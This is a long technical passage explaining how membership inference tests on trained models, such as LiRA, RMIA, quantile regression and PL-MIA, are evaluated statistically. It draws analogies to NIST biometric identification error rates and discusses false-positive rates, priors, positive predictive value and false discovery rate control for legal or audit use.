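A phone performs verification when it checks its owner's face. The user claims one identity, and the matcher compares the new sample, called the probe, with that person's reference. In identification, the system compares the probe with a gallery of references from N enrolled people and returns a list of likely candidates.

In a closed-set search, the person is certain to be in the gallery. Watson, Fiumara and colleagues give the example of a cruise ship on which every passenger is enrolled, in *Fingerprint Vendor Technology Evaluation*, a NIST report on tests that began in 2012. The system only has to identify which passenger it is, so testers can count how often the right one comes first on its list. In an open-set search, such as a police search for somebody arrested for the first time, the person may not be enrolled, so the system also has to recognize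 when nobody in the gallery matches.

Open-set searches have their own two error rates:

- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not enrolled that return at least one candidate at or above the threshold.
- The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold.

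Watson and colleagues consider the closed-set measure inadequate because it ignores how strong a match is and does not count false positives. In results from *Friction Ridge Technology Evaluations at NIST* (Fiumara, 2025), matchers from two companies score almost the same on this measure but differ widely at a fixed FPIR. The searches used fingerprints like those left at crime scenes, which are much harder to match than prints taken deliberately. The latest matchers from Innovatrics and Hisign put the right person first in 95.5% and 95.1% of searches, but at an FPIR of 1%, Innovatrics's matcher missed 8% of enrolled people and Hisign's missed 53%. Hisign's first submission had put the right person first less often, in 92.6% of searches, but had missed only 18% at the same FPIR.

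Ranking causes the same problem in membership testing. Scanning a list of records for members is an open-set search, because the developer may have used none of them. Sorting the list by score still puts one record at the top.

### From the false match rate to the false positive identification rate

Suppose that the person is not enrolled and that each comparison with somebody in the gallery produces a false match with a probability equal to the FMR. One comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N avoid one with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

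FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

For an FMR of one in a million, this gives:

| People enrolled | Expected false matches per search | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,600,000 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 5,000,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

A matcher with a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million would return at least one false match in about 80% of searches against 1.6 million people. When N, the number of people enrolled, times the FMR is small, the false-positive identification rate (FPIR) is close to that product. An operator who wants an FPIR of 0.1% with 1.6 million people enrolled therefore needs an FMR of about one in 1.6 billion. At the FMR of one in 10,000 that NIST accepts for logging in, each search would return about 160 false matches.

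The comparisons in one search share a probe, so they may not be independent. If 10% of probes had an FMR of one in 100,000 and the rest never produced a false match, the average FMR would still be one in a million. But in searches against 1.6 million people, those 10% of probes would produce about 16 false matches each, and the FPIR would be 10% instead of the 80% expected if comparisons were independent. Whether or not the comparisons are independent, the FPIR can't be higher than N × FMR, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

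The formula also assumes that the software scores each reference separately. Watson and colleagues left the method of searching the gallery to the software under test and measured the FPIR directly.

### NIST's fingerprint searches

NIST held its first large test of one-to-many fingerprint searches in 2003 and its second in 2012. In 2025 it relaunched the test as a continuing service, to which companies can submit new matchers at any time. NIST's *Exemplar One-to-Many Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation* (2025) describes the design. "Exemplar" prints are taken deliberately from a known person, and friction ridges are the lines on the skin.

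A company submits its matcher as a software library, and NIST runs it on its own computers. Police, border officials and other government employees collected most of the images in the course of their work. The companies can't see the protected images before, during or after the test, so they can't adjust their software to them. NIST tests the programs that extract and search for fingerprint features, not the complete systems that police forces or border agencies use.

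The relaunched test began by repeating the 2012 one, with galleries of 1.6 million people for pairs of index fingers, 3 million for "identification flats" and 5 million for other sets of ten fingers. Identification flats are three images: one for each hand, with its four fingers pressed down together, and one of both thumbs. The test uses about 30,000 probes of each kind, and about a third of them have a mate in the gallery. NIST measures the FPIR with the remaining 20,000 or so. For each of these searches it takes the highest score anybody in the gallery received, because that score determines whether the search returns a false match.

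The table below compares the lowest miss rates from the 2012 test with those of two recent matchers, all at an FPIR of 0.001. NIST's *FRIFTE E1N Report Card* (2026) gives the figures for NEC's matcher, and NIST's *Friction Ridge Image and Features (FRIF) Technology Evaluation (TE)* (2026) gives those for Identy.io's. "Plain" prints are pressed flat, and "rolled" prints record the finger from side to side.

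| Probe and gallery | People enrolled | Lowest, 2012 test | NEC, June 2026 | Identy.io, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two index fingers | 1.6 million | 0.27% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Identification flats | 3 million | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Ten fingers, plain to plain | 5 million | 0.13% | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| Ten fingers, plain to rolled | 5 million | 0.11% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| Ten fingers, rolled to rolled | 5 million | 0.10% | 0.03% | 0.08% |

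For two index fingers, NEC's miss rate is about a seventh of the lowest in the 2012 test. Its matcher missed about four of roughly 10,000 enrolled people, at a threshold that would correspond to an FMR of about one in 1.6 billion if comparisons were independent. The two recent matchers differ by only about two misses on this task, too few to say which is better. By comparison, even the strongest membership test in the previous section's bell-curve example missed more than half the members at an FPR of 0.1%.

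Thresholds can't be compared across matchers because each company chooses its own scale. To reach an FPIR of 0.001 with two index fingers, NIST set a threshold of 806 for NEC's matcher and 90.7 for Identy.io's. A third matcher, in NIST's *FpVTE 2012—Class A*, needed a threshold of 0.3088 and had the same miss rate as NEC's. Matchers can be compared fairly at a common false positive rate.

NEC's miss rate with plain prints of ten fingers depends heavily on where NIST fixes the FPIR. It is 0.19% at an FPIR of 0.001 but only 0.01% at 0.005, and the threshold falls from 1,670 to 351. At an FPIR of 0.001, only about 20 searches return false positives, so a few dozen unusually high scores among people believed not to be enrolled could cause this difference. Some of those people may in fact be in the gallery under another record, in which case the test counts a correct match as a false positive.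 Watson and colleagues describe such unknown mates as a significant problem for large tests. A membership tester has the same problem if some supposed non-members were in the training data.

Watson and colleagues also count every failure on an enrolled person as a miss, including when the software crashes or rejects a poor image, so a matcher can't improve its miss rate by skipping difficult cases. They report no FPIR below 0.001 because 20,000 non-mated searches are too few to measure a smaller rate with confidence.

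### How far the comparison with membership tests goes

The terms correspond closely:

| Biometrics | Membership testing |
|---|---|
| Genuine, or mated, comparison | Test of a member |
| Impostor, or non-mated, comparison | Test of a non-member |
| False match rate (FMR) | False-positive rate (FPR) |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Share of members missed, 1 − TPR |
| FNMR at a fixed FMR | TPR at a fixed FPR |
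| DET plot | ROC curve on logarithmic axes |
| Verification of one claimed identity | Test of one named record |
| Identification, a search of N enrolled people | Scan of a list of N records |
| FPIR | Chance that a list without members yields at least one flag |

As in a biometric search, the chance of a false match also grows with the number of records tested. If a publisher tests 1,000 articles, none of which the developer used, at an FPR of 0.1%, the test flags one article on average. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 63%. To bring that chance down to 0.1%, the publisher needs an FPR of about one in a million for each article. When a publisher scans a whole archive and then brings a case about the one flagged article, the FPR for a single named record understates the risk of a false accusation.

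The main difference is that biometric testers can run the same matcher repeatedly, because it is a fixed program. NIST can use one file to compare thousands of people who are not enrolled against millions who are. An operator can then use that file with the threshold that NIST measured, so only the people differ from the test. A tester can also compare one person's reference with millions of strangers, which gives a false match rate for that reference alone.

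A trained model is one outcome of a random process. The developer selected the training data from a larger supply, and the training program usually set the initial weights at random and shuffled the examples. Another run could have given the same non-member record a different score. The false-positive rate for a disputed record covers all the models that training without it might have produced. The tester has only one model and does not know whether it was trained without the record.

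Testing a million known non-members on that model does not fill the gap, because the scores all come from one training run and the share above the threshold is an average over other records. In the table of terms, the model corresponds to the probe and the list of records to the gallery. NIST's 20,000 searches for people who are not enrolled would therefore correspond to 20,000 separately trained models, and scanning a list on one model is a single search. If that training run happened to give many non-members high scores, their false flags would occur together.

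A user can put a finger back on the scanner and get a new image with new noise. The tester can't take a second measurement this way, because another query to the same model returns a result of the same training run.

Some biometric systems are more like a trained model. Certain face recognition methods use all the enrolled images to work out which features to measure, so enrolling one person changes everyone's reference. According to the ISO/IEC standard, impostor comparisons with an enrolled person are then biased. To avoid this, the standard recommends that the tester leave that person out, enrol everyone else again, and compare the omitted person with the new references, repeating the process for each person. The equivalent for a membership test is to retrain the model many times without the disputed record and score the record each time.

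## How is the likelihood ratio estimated for a single record?

The standard way to estimate a record's likelihood ratio is LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues proposed. It compares the model under test, called the target model, with shadow models trained with and without the record.

### Why nobody can compute the true ratio

The ideal test would use all of the target model's weights, but no formula gives their probability densities. A tester can only run the training program again, and each run gives one point in a space with one dimension per weight, often millions in total. Even a model with 20 weights that could each take ten values would have 10²⁰ possible versions, far too many to estimate their probabilities by counting.

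LiRA therefore uses a single number, the model's confidence in the record's correct label. A few hundred training runs are enough to estimate roughly how that number varies. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) cites a 2019 analysis by Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues in which the best possible test needs only the model's loss on the record. That analysis simplifies the training process, so a real model's weights may contain further evidence.

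### The procedure, step by step

1. The tester draws many training sets from a source like the developer's and trains a shadow model on each. Half of the sets include the disputed record.
2. The tester asks every shadow model for its confidence p in the record's correct label and converts it to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. The tester fits one bell curve to the logits from models trained with the record and another to the logits from models trained without it. Each curve has a mean and a variance, so there are four numbers to estimate.
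4. The tester queries the target model and converts its confidence to a logit x. The estimated likelihood ratio is the height of the "with" curve at x divided by the height of the "without" curve.

The same shadow models can be used for many records. If each model is trained on a random half of a large collection, every record in the collection will be in the training data of about half the models.

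The test uses the logit of the model's confidence so that bell curves fit the values. Confidence can't go above 100%, so the values for an easy record bunch up just below that limit, and the loss has a long tail on one side. The logit has no upper or lower limit, and is 0 at a confidence of 50%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Carlini and colleagues tried several scales and found that the AUC was always between 68% and 72%, but the TPR at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude.

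The shadow models have to resemble the target model. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, getting the network design slightly wrong or sharing no training data with the developer made little difference, but the TPR fell when the tester's images came from a different source. The TPR also depended on whether the tester correctly guessed if the developer had trained on mirrored and shifted copies of each image.

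### Why each record needs its own comparison

The table below applies the procedure to three invented photographs. The logits have a standard deviation of 1 without the photograph and 0.8 with it. Members usually have the smaller spread. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) puts the ratio of member to non-member variance between 0 and 1 for real models.

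| Photograph | Mean logit without it | Mean logit with it | Target model's confidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | −2 (12%) | 1.5 (82%) | 80% | 380 |
| Unusual | 2 (88%) | 4.5 (98.9%) | 99.2% | 62 |
| Easy | 6 (99.75%) | 6.5 (99.85%) | 99.9% | 1.7 |

For the unusual photograph, a confidence of 99.2% is a logit of 4.82. At that point the "with" curve has a height of 0.460 and the "without" curve has a height of 0.0075, which gives a likelihood ratio of 62.

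A single loss threshold would rank the three photographs in the opposite order. The easy one has the lowest loss, but any decent model would be confident about it. The mislabelled one has the highest loss, but a model trained without it would rarely give the wrong label 80% confidence.

Real images differ in the same way. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and plotted the distribution of losses on four images, with and without each image in the training data. Some images had a low loss even when the model had not trained on them. Others had a high loss until the model trained on them, and some stayed hard to fit even then. In another experiment, they added 1,000 images to the training data and measured how far apart the two distributions were for each image. The distributions almost coincided for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Images from another collection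 were somewhat easier to detect, and images with random labels were much easier.

LiRA fits its curves to each record separately, as Jälkö and colleagues describe. Testers then usually apply one threshold to the ratios of all records, so the FPR they report is still an average over records.

### The offline version

The procedure above is the "online" version, which requires new shadow models whenever a new record comes up. Carlini and colleagues also proposed an "offline" version, in which the tester trains all the shadow models in advance and never includes the disputed record. This gives only the "without" curve. The tester calculates the probability that a non-member would have a logit at least as high as the target model's:

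p_out = probability that Z ≥ x, where Z follows N(μ_out, σ_out²).

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), which re-evaluates LiRA in conditions less favourable to the tester, the test flags a record if p_out is below the target FPR. The three photographs have p_out values of 0.035%, 0.24% and 18%, so at a target of 0.1% the test flags only the mislabelled one.

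The offline test is a one-sided significance test. It measures how unlikely such a high score would be for a non-member, but not whether a member would be more likely to get it. Suppose the mean logit is 2 without a record and 2.5 with it, with the same standard deviations as before, and the target model's logit is 5.1. Then p_out is just under 0.1%, so the offline test flags the record. But such a high logit is even rarer among members, and the likelihood ratio is 0.78, which is slight evidence that the record was not in the training data.

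The offline version has one advantage for a claim about a single record. If the "without" curve is right, a cut-off of 0.1% gives an FPR of 0.1% for that record. A threshold on the likelihood ratio gives a different FPR for each record, although the 1/t bound still applies.

At an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues found that offline LiRA identified 7.1% of members and online LiRA identified 8.4%. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* later reported a much wider gap on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. At an FPR of 0.01%, offline LiRA identified 2.7% of members and online LiRA identified 11.6%. The offline version is mainly useful because it saves work when new records keep coming in. In a dispute about one known record, a tester who has the resources to train shadow models can usually train some with the record too.

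### What LiRA found in 2022

Carlini and colleagues ran older tests on the same models for comparison. Yeom and colleagues' test uses one loss threshold for all records. Shokri and colleagues train a classifier on the outputs of shadow models to recognize members, and Liwei Song and Prateek Mittal compare each record with members and non-members from the same class.

Three of the older tests adjust for the individual record. Yunhui Long and colleagues make confident guesses only about outliers. Lauren Watson and colleagues compare the model's loss on the record with the average loss of models trained without it. Sablayrolles and colleagues set a threshold about halfway between the average loss of models trained with the record and that of models trained without it.

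The table gives the results with 256 shadow models for the tests that use them. The last column is the balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Test | CIFAR-10, TPR at 0.001% FPR | CIFAR-10, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100, TPR at 0.001% FPR | CIFAR-100, TPR at 0.1% FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 59.6% |
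| Song and Mittal | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 59.5% |
| Long and colleagues | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 53.5% |
| Lauren Watson and colleagues | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 59.1% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 56.3% |
| LiRA | 2.2% | 8.4% | 11.2% | 27.6% | 63.8% |

The three tests that adjust for the individual record find far more members at an FPR of 0.1% than the three that don't, although their accuracy is no better. LiRA improves on all of them for images. On the text dataset WikiText-103, it found only 1.4% of members at the same FPR, compared with 1.1% for Lauren Watson and colleagues' test.

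Carlini and colleagues also added LiRA's components one at a time on CIFAR-10. At an FPR of 0.1%, giving each record its own loss threshold raised the TPR from zero to 1.7%. Using the logit scale raised it to 1.9%, and fitting bell curves raised it to 5.6%. Querying the target model with mirrored and shifted copies of the image raised it to 8.4%.

LiRA treats the scores of these copies as independent and multiplies their likelihood ratios. This may be fine for ranking records, but it can exaggerate the evidence about a single record. If a mirrored copy of the unusual photograph always got the same score as the original, it would add no information, yet multiplying the two ratios would raise the result from 62 to about 3,800.

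### How the model's uncertainty affects the ratio

A high likelihood ratio is likely only if training on the record changes the model's output noticeably compared with the ordinary variation between training runs. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, analyse three things that affect this:

- Calibration error is how far the model's average confidence in a record it trained on exceeds the true probability of the label. It makes members easier to detect.
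- Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data itself, as when a blurred photograph could equally well show a cat or a dog. It makes members harder to detect.
- Epistemic uncertainty comes from having limited training data, so that models trained on different samples disagree. It also makes members harder to detect.

They describe the confidence with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. Suppose the average confidence is 50% without the record and 60% with it. If the confidence varies between training runs with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, their formulas give a best possible TPR of 0.56% at an FPR of 0.1%. Halving the standard deviation raises that TPR to 1.7%, because the same average effect of training on the record is easier to detect when training runs vary less.

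The analysis assumes that the tester knows both distributions exactly, so it gives an upper limit on what the tester could learn from the model's output. Zhu and colleagues also find that a tester learns most from the probabilities of all the labels, less from the probability of the correct label alone, and least from a list of plausible labels without probabilities.

The gap between training and test accuracy, the usual measure of overfitting, doesn't fully capture how easily a model's training records can be detected. Carlini and colleagues found CIFAR-10 models with identical gaps where one model's training records were 100 times easier to detect than another's.

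### How much of the Neyman-Pearson guarantee is left

LiRA computes its ratio from fitted curves, so the Neyman-Pearson guarantee holds for those curves but not necessarily for the true distributions. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* that LiRA may not be the most powerful test if the scores don't follow bell curves.

The difference between fitting a curve and counting shadow models matters most in the tails. Suppose a tester has 128 shadow models trained without the record. On the fitted curve, the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. The expected number of shadow models above that threshold is 0.13, and for an FPR of 0.001% it is 0.0013, so the tester will probably have none above either threshold. A test that only counts shadow models can't aim for an FPR below 1 in 128, or about 0.8%. LiRA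 can aim lower because it assumes a shape for the part of the curve where there is no data.

That assumption can greatly change the ratio. The mislabelled photograph has a logit 3.4 standard deviations above the average for non-members. If non-member logits followed the thicker-tailed Laplace distribution, with the same mean and variance, the photograph's likelihood ratio would be 84 instead of 380. The 128 shadow models might not show which distribution is right.

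Bell curves can also give strange ratios at extreme logits. For the unusual photograph, the ratio rises to about 7,400 at a logit of 8.9 and then falls, because the "with" curve is narrower. Above a logit of 14.6, or a confidence of about 99.99995%, the ratio drops below 1, so the assumed shape alone makes extreme confidence count as evidence that the photograph was not in the training data.

*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* checks the fit with a standard test of normality, using 127 shadow models trained with each image and 127 trained without it. The bell curves generally fit well, but better for some images than others. At an FPR of 0.1%, the paper's own test, which also uses bell curves, finds 9.6% of members among the third of images with the best fit and 7.5% among the third with the worst. The test therefore keeps most of its power where the fit is worst, but 127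 observations are too few to show whether the curve is right at the 0.1% threshold.

This problem affects LiRA's published TPRs less, because Carlini and colleagues set thresholds using the scores of thousands of known non-members. A bad fit would lower the TPR, but the reported FPR would still be correct for those records. But an expert who tells a court that the likelihood ratio for one photograph is 380 relies directly on the fitted tail.

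The lemma also can't make up for information that the tester discards. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and has a loss for each. The simplest way to apply LiRA is to average these losses. Rossi and colleagues instead fitted joint bell curves to the losses of all the tokens in a sequence, including the correlations between them. In tests with 64 models trained on short conversations, this found up to 87.5 times as many members as averaging did at an FPR of 0.01%.

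### Working with fewer shadow models

Even if the logits follow bell curves, the tester has to estimate the mean and variance from a limited number of shadow models. With 128 models trained without the record, an offline threshold set for an FPR of 0.1% has an average FPR of about 0.13%. With only four, the average FPR is 3.5%, because the estimated variance is often much too small.

With fewer than 64 shadow models in total, LiRA works better if it uses one variance for all records and estimates only the means for each record. With 1,024 models, sharing the variance lowers the TPR on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 8.4% to 7.9%.

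Brännvall shows that LiRA belongs to a family of tests that differ in how much they estimate for each record. RMIA, a 2024 test by Sajjad Zarifzadeh, Philippe Liu and Reza Shokri, is one of the simpler tests. It divides the target model's confidence by the average confidence of the shadow models and compares this ratio with the ratios for other records. In experiments on 12 combinations of dataset and model, the simpler tests generally found more members at low FPRs with eight shadow models, but LiRA and similar tests found more with 254. LiRA and similar tests overtook the simpler ones at around 32 to 64 shadow models.

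Brännvall's own test, BaVarIA, starts from a variance typical of all records and moves towards the record's own as the number of shadow models grows. This avoids an abrupt switch between a common variance and separate ones. One version also replaces the bell curve with Student's t-distribution, whose thicker tails allow for uncertainty about the variance. The offline version of BaVarIA beat offline LiRA on 10 of the 12 combinations.

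### Thresholds learned from known non-members

Training even a few shadow models may take too much compute if the target model is large. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023) avoid shadow models in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*. They collect records the developer is known not to have used and measure the target model's score on each. They then train a second model to predict, from a record, the threshold that only a share α of similar non-members would exceed. The test flags a disputed record if its score is above its predicted threshold.

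The second model learns by minimizing the pinball loss. For α = 0.1%, a threshold one unit above a non-member's score adds 0.001 to the loss, and a threshold one unit below adds 0.999. The total loss is lowest when one non-member in 1,000 scores above its threshold.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method did better than LiRA with eight shadow models. At an FPR of 0.1%, the published figures correspond to a TPR of about 28% for the new method and 8% for LiRA. On CIFAR-10, which has far fewer training images, LiRA did better, with a TPR of about 1.5% against 0.2% for the new method.

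Bertran and colleagues prove that quantile regression has the intended FPR on average over non-members. With a flexible enough second model, this also holds within chosen groups, such as all photographs of dogs. They don't prove it for an individual record, and the method doesn't measure how one record's score varies between training runs. LiRA compares the disputed photograph's score with its scores on other models, while quantile regression compares it with the scores of similar photographs on the same model. If a photograph is easier to classify than others that look like it, quantile regression may flag it even though the developer never used it. LiRA could detect this error because shadow models trained without the photograph would also be confident about it.

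### Comparing likelihood ratios in pairs

*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, published in September 2026, combines LiRA's ratio with a comparison against known non-members. Its test, PL-MIA, works as follows:

1. The tester calculates the logarithm of LiRA's ratio for the disputed record and for a set of known non-members, all on the same target model.
2. The tester subtracts each non-member's value from the disputed record's value and converts each difference to a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large between two non-members.
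3. The tester converts each p-value to tan((0.5 − p) × π) and averages the results. A p-value of 0.5 gives 0, 0.01 gives about 32 and 0.001 gives about 318, so a few strong comparisons can dominate the average.
4. The test flags the record if the average reaches tan((0.5 − α) × π), which is about 318 for an FPR of 0.1%.

RMIA also makes pairwise comparisons but only counts how many the disputed record wins. PL-MIA keeps the size of each difference.

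With 254 shadow models, used online, the TPRs at an FPR of 0.01% were:

| Dataset | LiRA | RMIA | PL-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.3% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.6% | 12.7% | 16.8% |
| CINIC-10 | 4.8% | 6.8% | 7.1% |

PL-MIA's gain over RMIA is substantial on CIFAR-100, but on the other two datasets it is smaller than the variation between target models. PL-MIA also needs many shadow models. With only four on CIFAR-100, it found 0.01% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, no better than chance, while RMIA found 3.8%.

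It is unclear why PL-MIA finds more members than LiRA. If the tester compares every record with the same non-members on the same target model, a higher LiRA ratio always gives a higher PL-MIA score, so the two tests rank the records identically and have the same ROC curve. The PL-MIA paper also proves that scoring a record by the number of comparisons it wins leaves LiRA's power unchanged when members and non-members have equal variances. The measured gain probably comes from some other difference in how the researchers implemented the two tests.

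The pairwise comparison sets a threshold that accounts for the target model. If a training run happens to give many non-members high ratios, the disputed record has to stand out from them. The threshold formula assumes that the p-values are independent, but they aren't, because they all involve the disputed record. In the paper's experiments on the three image datasets, the achieved FPR still stayed below the nominal one.

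## If a record is flagged, how probable is it that it was a member?

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that the test flags a record if the record was not in the training data. A court or regulator instead wants to know the probability that a flagged record was in the training data. Statisticians call this the positive predictive value (PPV), or precision. It depends on the test's true-positive and false-positive rates and on the prior, which is the probability of membership before seeing the test result.

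### From the prior to the positive predictive value

Write π for the prior. Among all records like the one in question, a share π × TPR are members that the test flags, and a share (1 − π) × FPR are non-members that it flags. The PPV is the members' part of the total:

PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The formula is simpler in odds, which are a probability divided by the probability of the opposite. A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In this form,

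odds after the flag = prior odds × TPR / FPR.

On CIFAR-10, LiRA had a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%, so a flag multiplies the odds by 84:

| Prior | Prior odds | Odds after the flag | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 84 to 1 | 99% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 9.3 to 1 | 90% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.85 to 1 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.084 to 1 | 7.8% |

With a prior of 1%, more than half of the flagged records are non-members, even though the test flags only one non-member in 1,000. An FPR of 0.1% does not mean that a flagged record has a 99.9% chance of being a member, because the FPR is the probability that a non-member is flagged.

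Lawyers have made the same mistake. Balding (2010), in *Interpretation of DNA Evidence*, describes People v. Collins, a California robbery case from 1968. Witnesses had seen a black man with a beard and moustache and a blonde white woman with a ponytail escape in a yellow car. The prosecutor suggested a frequency for each feature, multiplied them, and invited the jury to consider the probability that the accused couple, who fitted the description, were not the robbers. At best, the product is the probability that a random couple would fit the description, and it is wrong even for that if the features tend to occur together, as beards and moustaches do.

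### Where the prior comes from

Carlini and colleagues preferred the TPR and FPR to precision because the two rates don't depend on the share of members in the population, which is often unknown. This is a good reason when researchers want to compare tests, but calculating the probability that one record was a member requires a prior. In the table above, a flag from the same test gives 99% or 7.8% depending on the prior, and someone who quotes 99% has assumed an even prior, whether or not they mention it.

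An auditor who doesn't know the prior can report how high it would have to be to reach a given PPV. If a flag multiplies the odds by 84, a PPV of 95% requires a prior of at least 18%, and a PPV of 99% requires at least 54%. The reader can then judge whether the other evidence supports a prior that high.

An even prior is sometimes realistic, as when somebody knows that a patient took part in one of two medical studies but not which, an example given in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020). In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues argue that the prior is usually much lower. Their example is a hospital that trains a model on the patients it admitted during an epidemic, where the non-members are everyone else in the city. They proposed the PPV as a measure of leakage for such cases and showed how far it can differ from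 the usual measures. Under a differential-privacy guarantee with ε = 5 and a negligible δ, a test with an FPR of 1% could in principle find 99% of members, but with 100 non-members for every member, about half of the records it flagged would be non-members.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that measured both rates for a large language model. The researchers repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. Their main test compared this model with a near-identical one that was trained without the documents and that no outsider would have. For documents that appeared once in training, the test had a TPR of 3.8% at an FPR of 1%. The PPV is then 79% at an even prior, 17% at a prior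 of 5%, and 0.8% at a prior of 0.2%, which is about the share of training slots the researchers replaced.

These figures hold only if the test has the stated FPR on the model in question. If the threshold shifts between models, the PPV changes, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* finds LiRA less reliable under such conditions.

### How many published tests reach 95%?

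Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 61 combinations of test and dataset from 13 papers. They called a result reliable if the test found some members at an FPR near zero and had a PPV of at least 95% at a prior of 10%, which they consider generous. At that prior, a PPV of 95% requires a TPR at least 171 times the FPR, so a test with an FPR of 0.1% would need to find about 17% of members. Only 16 of the 61 combinations met the standard.

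Many of the papers had not published all the necessary figures, so Jebreel and colleagues derived some from the PPV formula. They calculated the FPR from the precision and TPR at an even prior, or the precision from the TPR and FPR. These calculations are valid as long as all the figures come from the same threshold. On CIFAR-100, for example, Shokri and colleagues' test had a precision of 97% at an even prior, which implies a TPR about 32 times the FPR and a PPV of 78% at a prior of 10%.

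However, the result can depend on which threshold the reviewers chose. For LiRA on CIFAR-10, they used an FPR of 0.001%, at which the TPR is 2.2% and the PPV at a 10% prior is 99.6%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the PPV is 90% and LiRA would fail. They used 0.1% for LiRA on two other collections, and it failed on the shopping records with a PPV of 82% but passed on the hospital records with 97%.

Jebreel and colleagues took a weaker step when they assumed that a test with a measured precision of 100% has an FPR of zero, and so counted it as reliable at any prior. Ten of the 16 passes depend on this assumption. But a measured precision of 100% only shows that the researchers saw no false positives among the flagged records. One of these tests found about three members of CIFAR-10, and another found a single member of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A test with a true precision of 37% would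 get three flags out of three right 5% of the time.

On a collection of news articles, Jayaraman and colleagues' best test had a precision of 100% in all five runs at an even prior, but its average precision was 93% with ten non-members for every member. The review lists both figures, and the total of 16 leaves this combination out.

Another ten of the 61 combinations have no verdict because figures were missing. At least one of them could have been given a verdict anyway, because precision at a known prior is enough to calculate TPR/FPR. Jayaraman and colleagues' test on hospital records had a precision of 95.7% at an even prior. With the same threshold and a prior of 10%, its precision would be 71%, so it would have failed.

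In their review, Jebreel and colleagues also consider whether the target model avoids overfitting, whether it performs nearly as well as the best models, and whether the test is affordable. No test met both the 95% standard and all these conditions, and they conclude that membership tests are a weak threat to privacy. Cost matters less in a legal dispute than in a secret attack, since a party with a lot at stake may be willing to pay for hundreds of shadow models. The conditions on the target model matter in both cases, because a test that works only on overfitted models provides little evidence about a commercial one.

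### Scanning many records

A low prior is normal when scanning a large collection. Suppose a tester scans a million records, 1,000 of them members, using the test with a TPR of 8.4% and an FPR of 0.1%. The test flags 84 members and 999 non-members. With LiRA's stricter threshold, which gave a TPR of 2.2% at an FPR of 0.001%, it would flag 22 members and about 10 non-members. This raises the PPV from 7.8% to 69%, but the test now misses 978 of the 1,000 members.

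False matches also accumulate in biometric database searches, where the false positive identification rate (FPIR) rises with the number of people enrolled. But a person normally has only one correct match in the database, a good fingerprint matcher nearly always finds it, and an examiner can then compare the few candidates by eye. In a membership scan, the number of members is unknown and may be zero, the test misses most of them, and there may be no second method for checking flagged records.

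Instead of fixing the FPR, the tester can limit the share of wrong records on the final list. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flagged records that are non-members, which counts as zero if the test flags nothing. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard way to control it in 1995. For a membership test with m candidates, n known non-members and an FDR limit of q, it works like this:

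1. The tester counts how many known non-members score at least as high as a candidate, adds one, and divides by n + 1. This gives the candidate's p-value.
2. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. The tester finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is no more than r × q / m.
4. The test flags the r candidates with the smallest p-values.

At a p-value threshold of t, we expect at most about m × t non-members on the list. If the list has r records, the estimated share of non-members is therefore m × t / r, which step 3 keeps at or below q. With a million candidates and a limit of 10%, a list of 100 records requires p-values of at most one in 100,000. The tester needs at least 99,999 known non-members to get a p-value that small.

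Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) apply this procedure to membership tests in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*. In the version they describe in detail, the tester trains shadow models and uses their outputs to train a classifier that scores how much a record resembles a non-member. The tester then uses known non-members to calculate p-values and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select the list. The method can also use scores from an existing test, such as LiRA.

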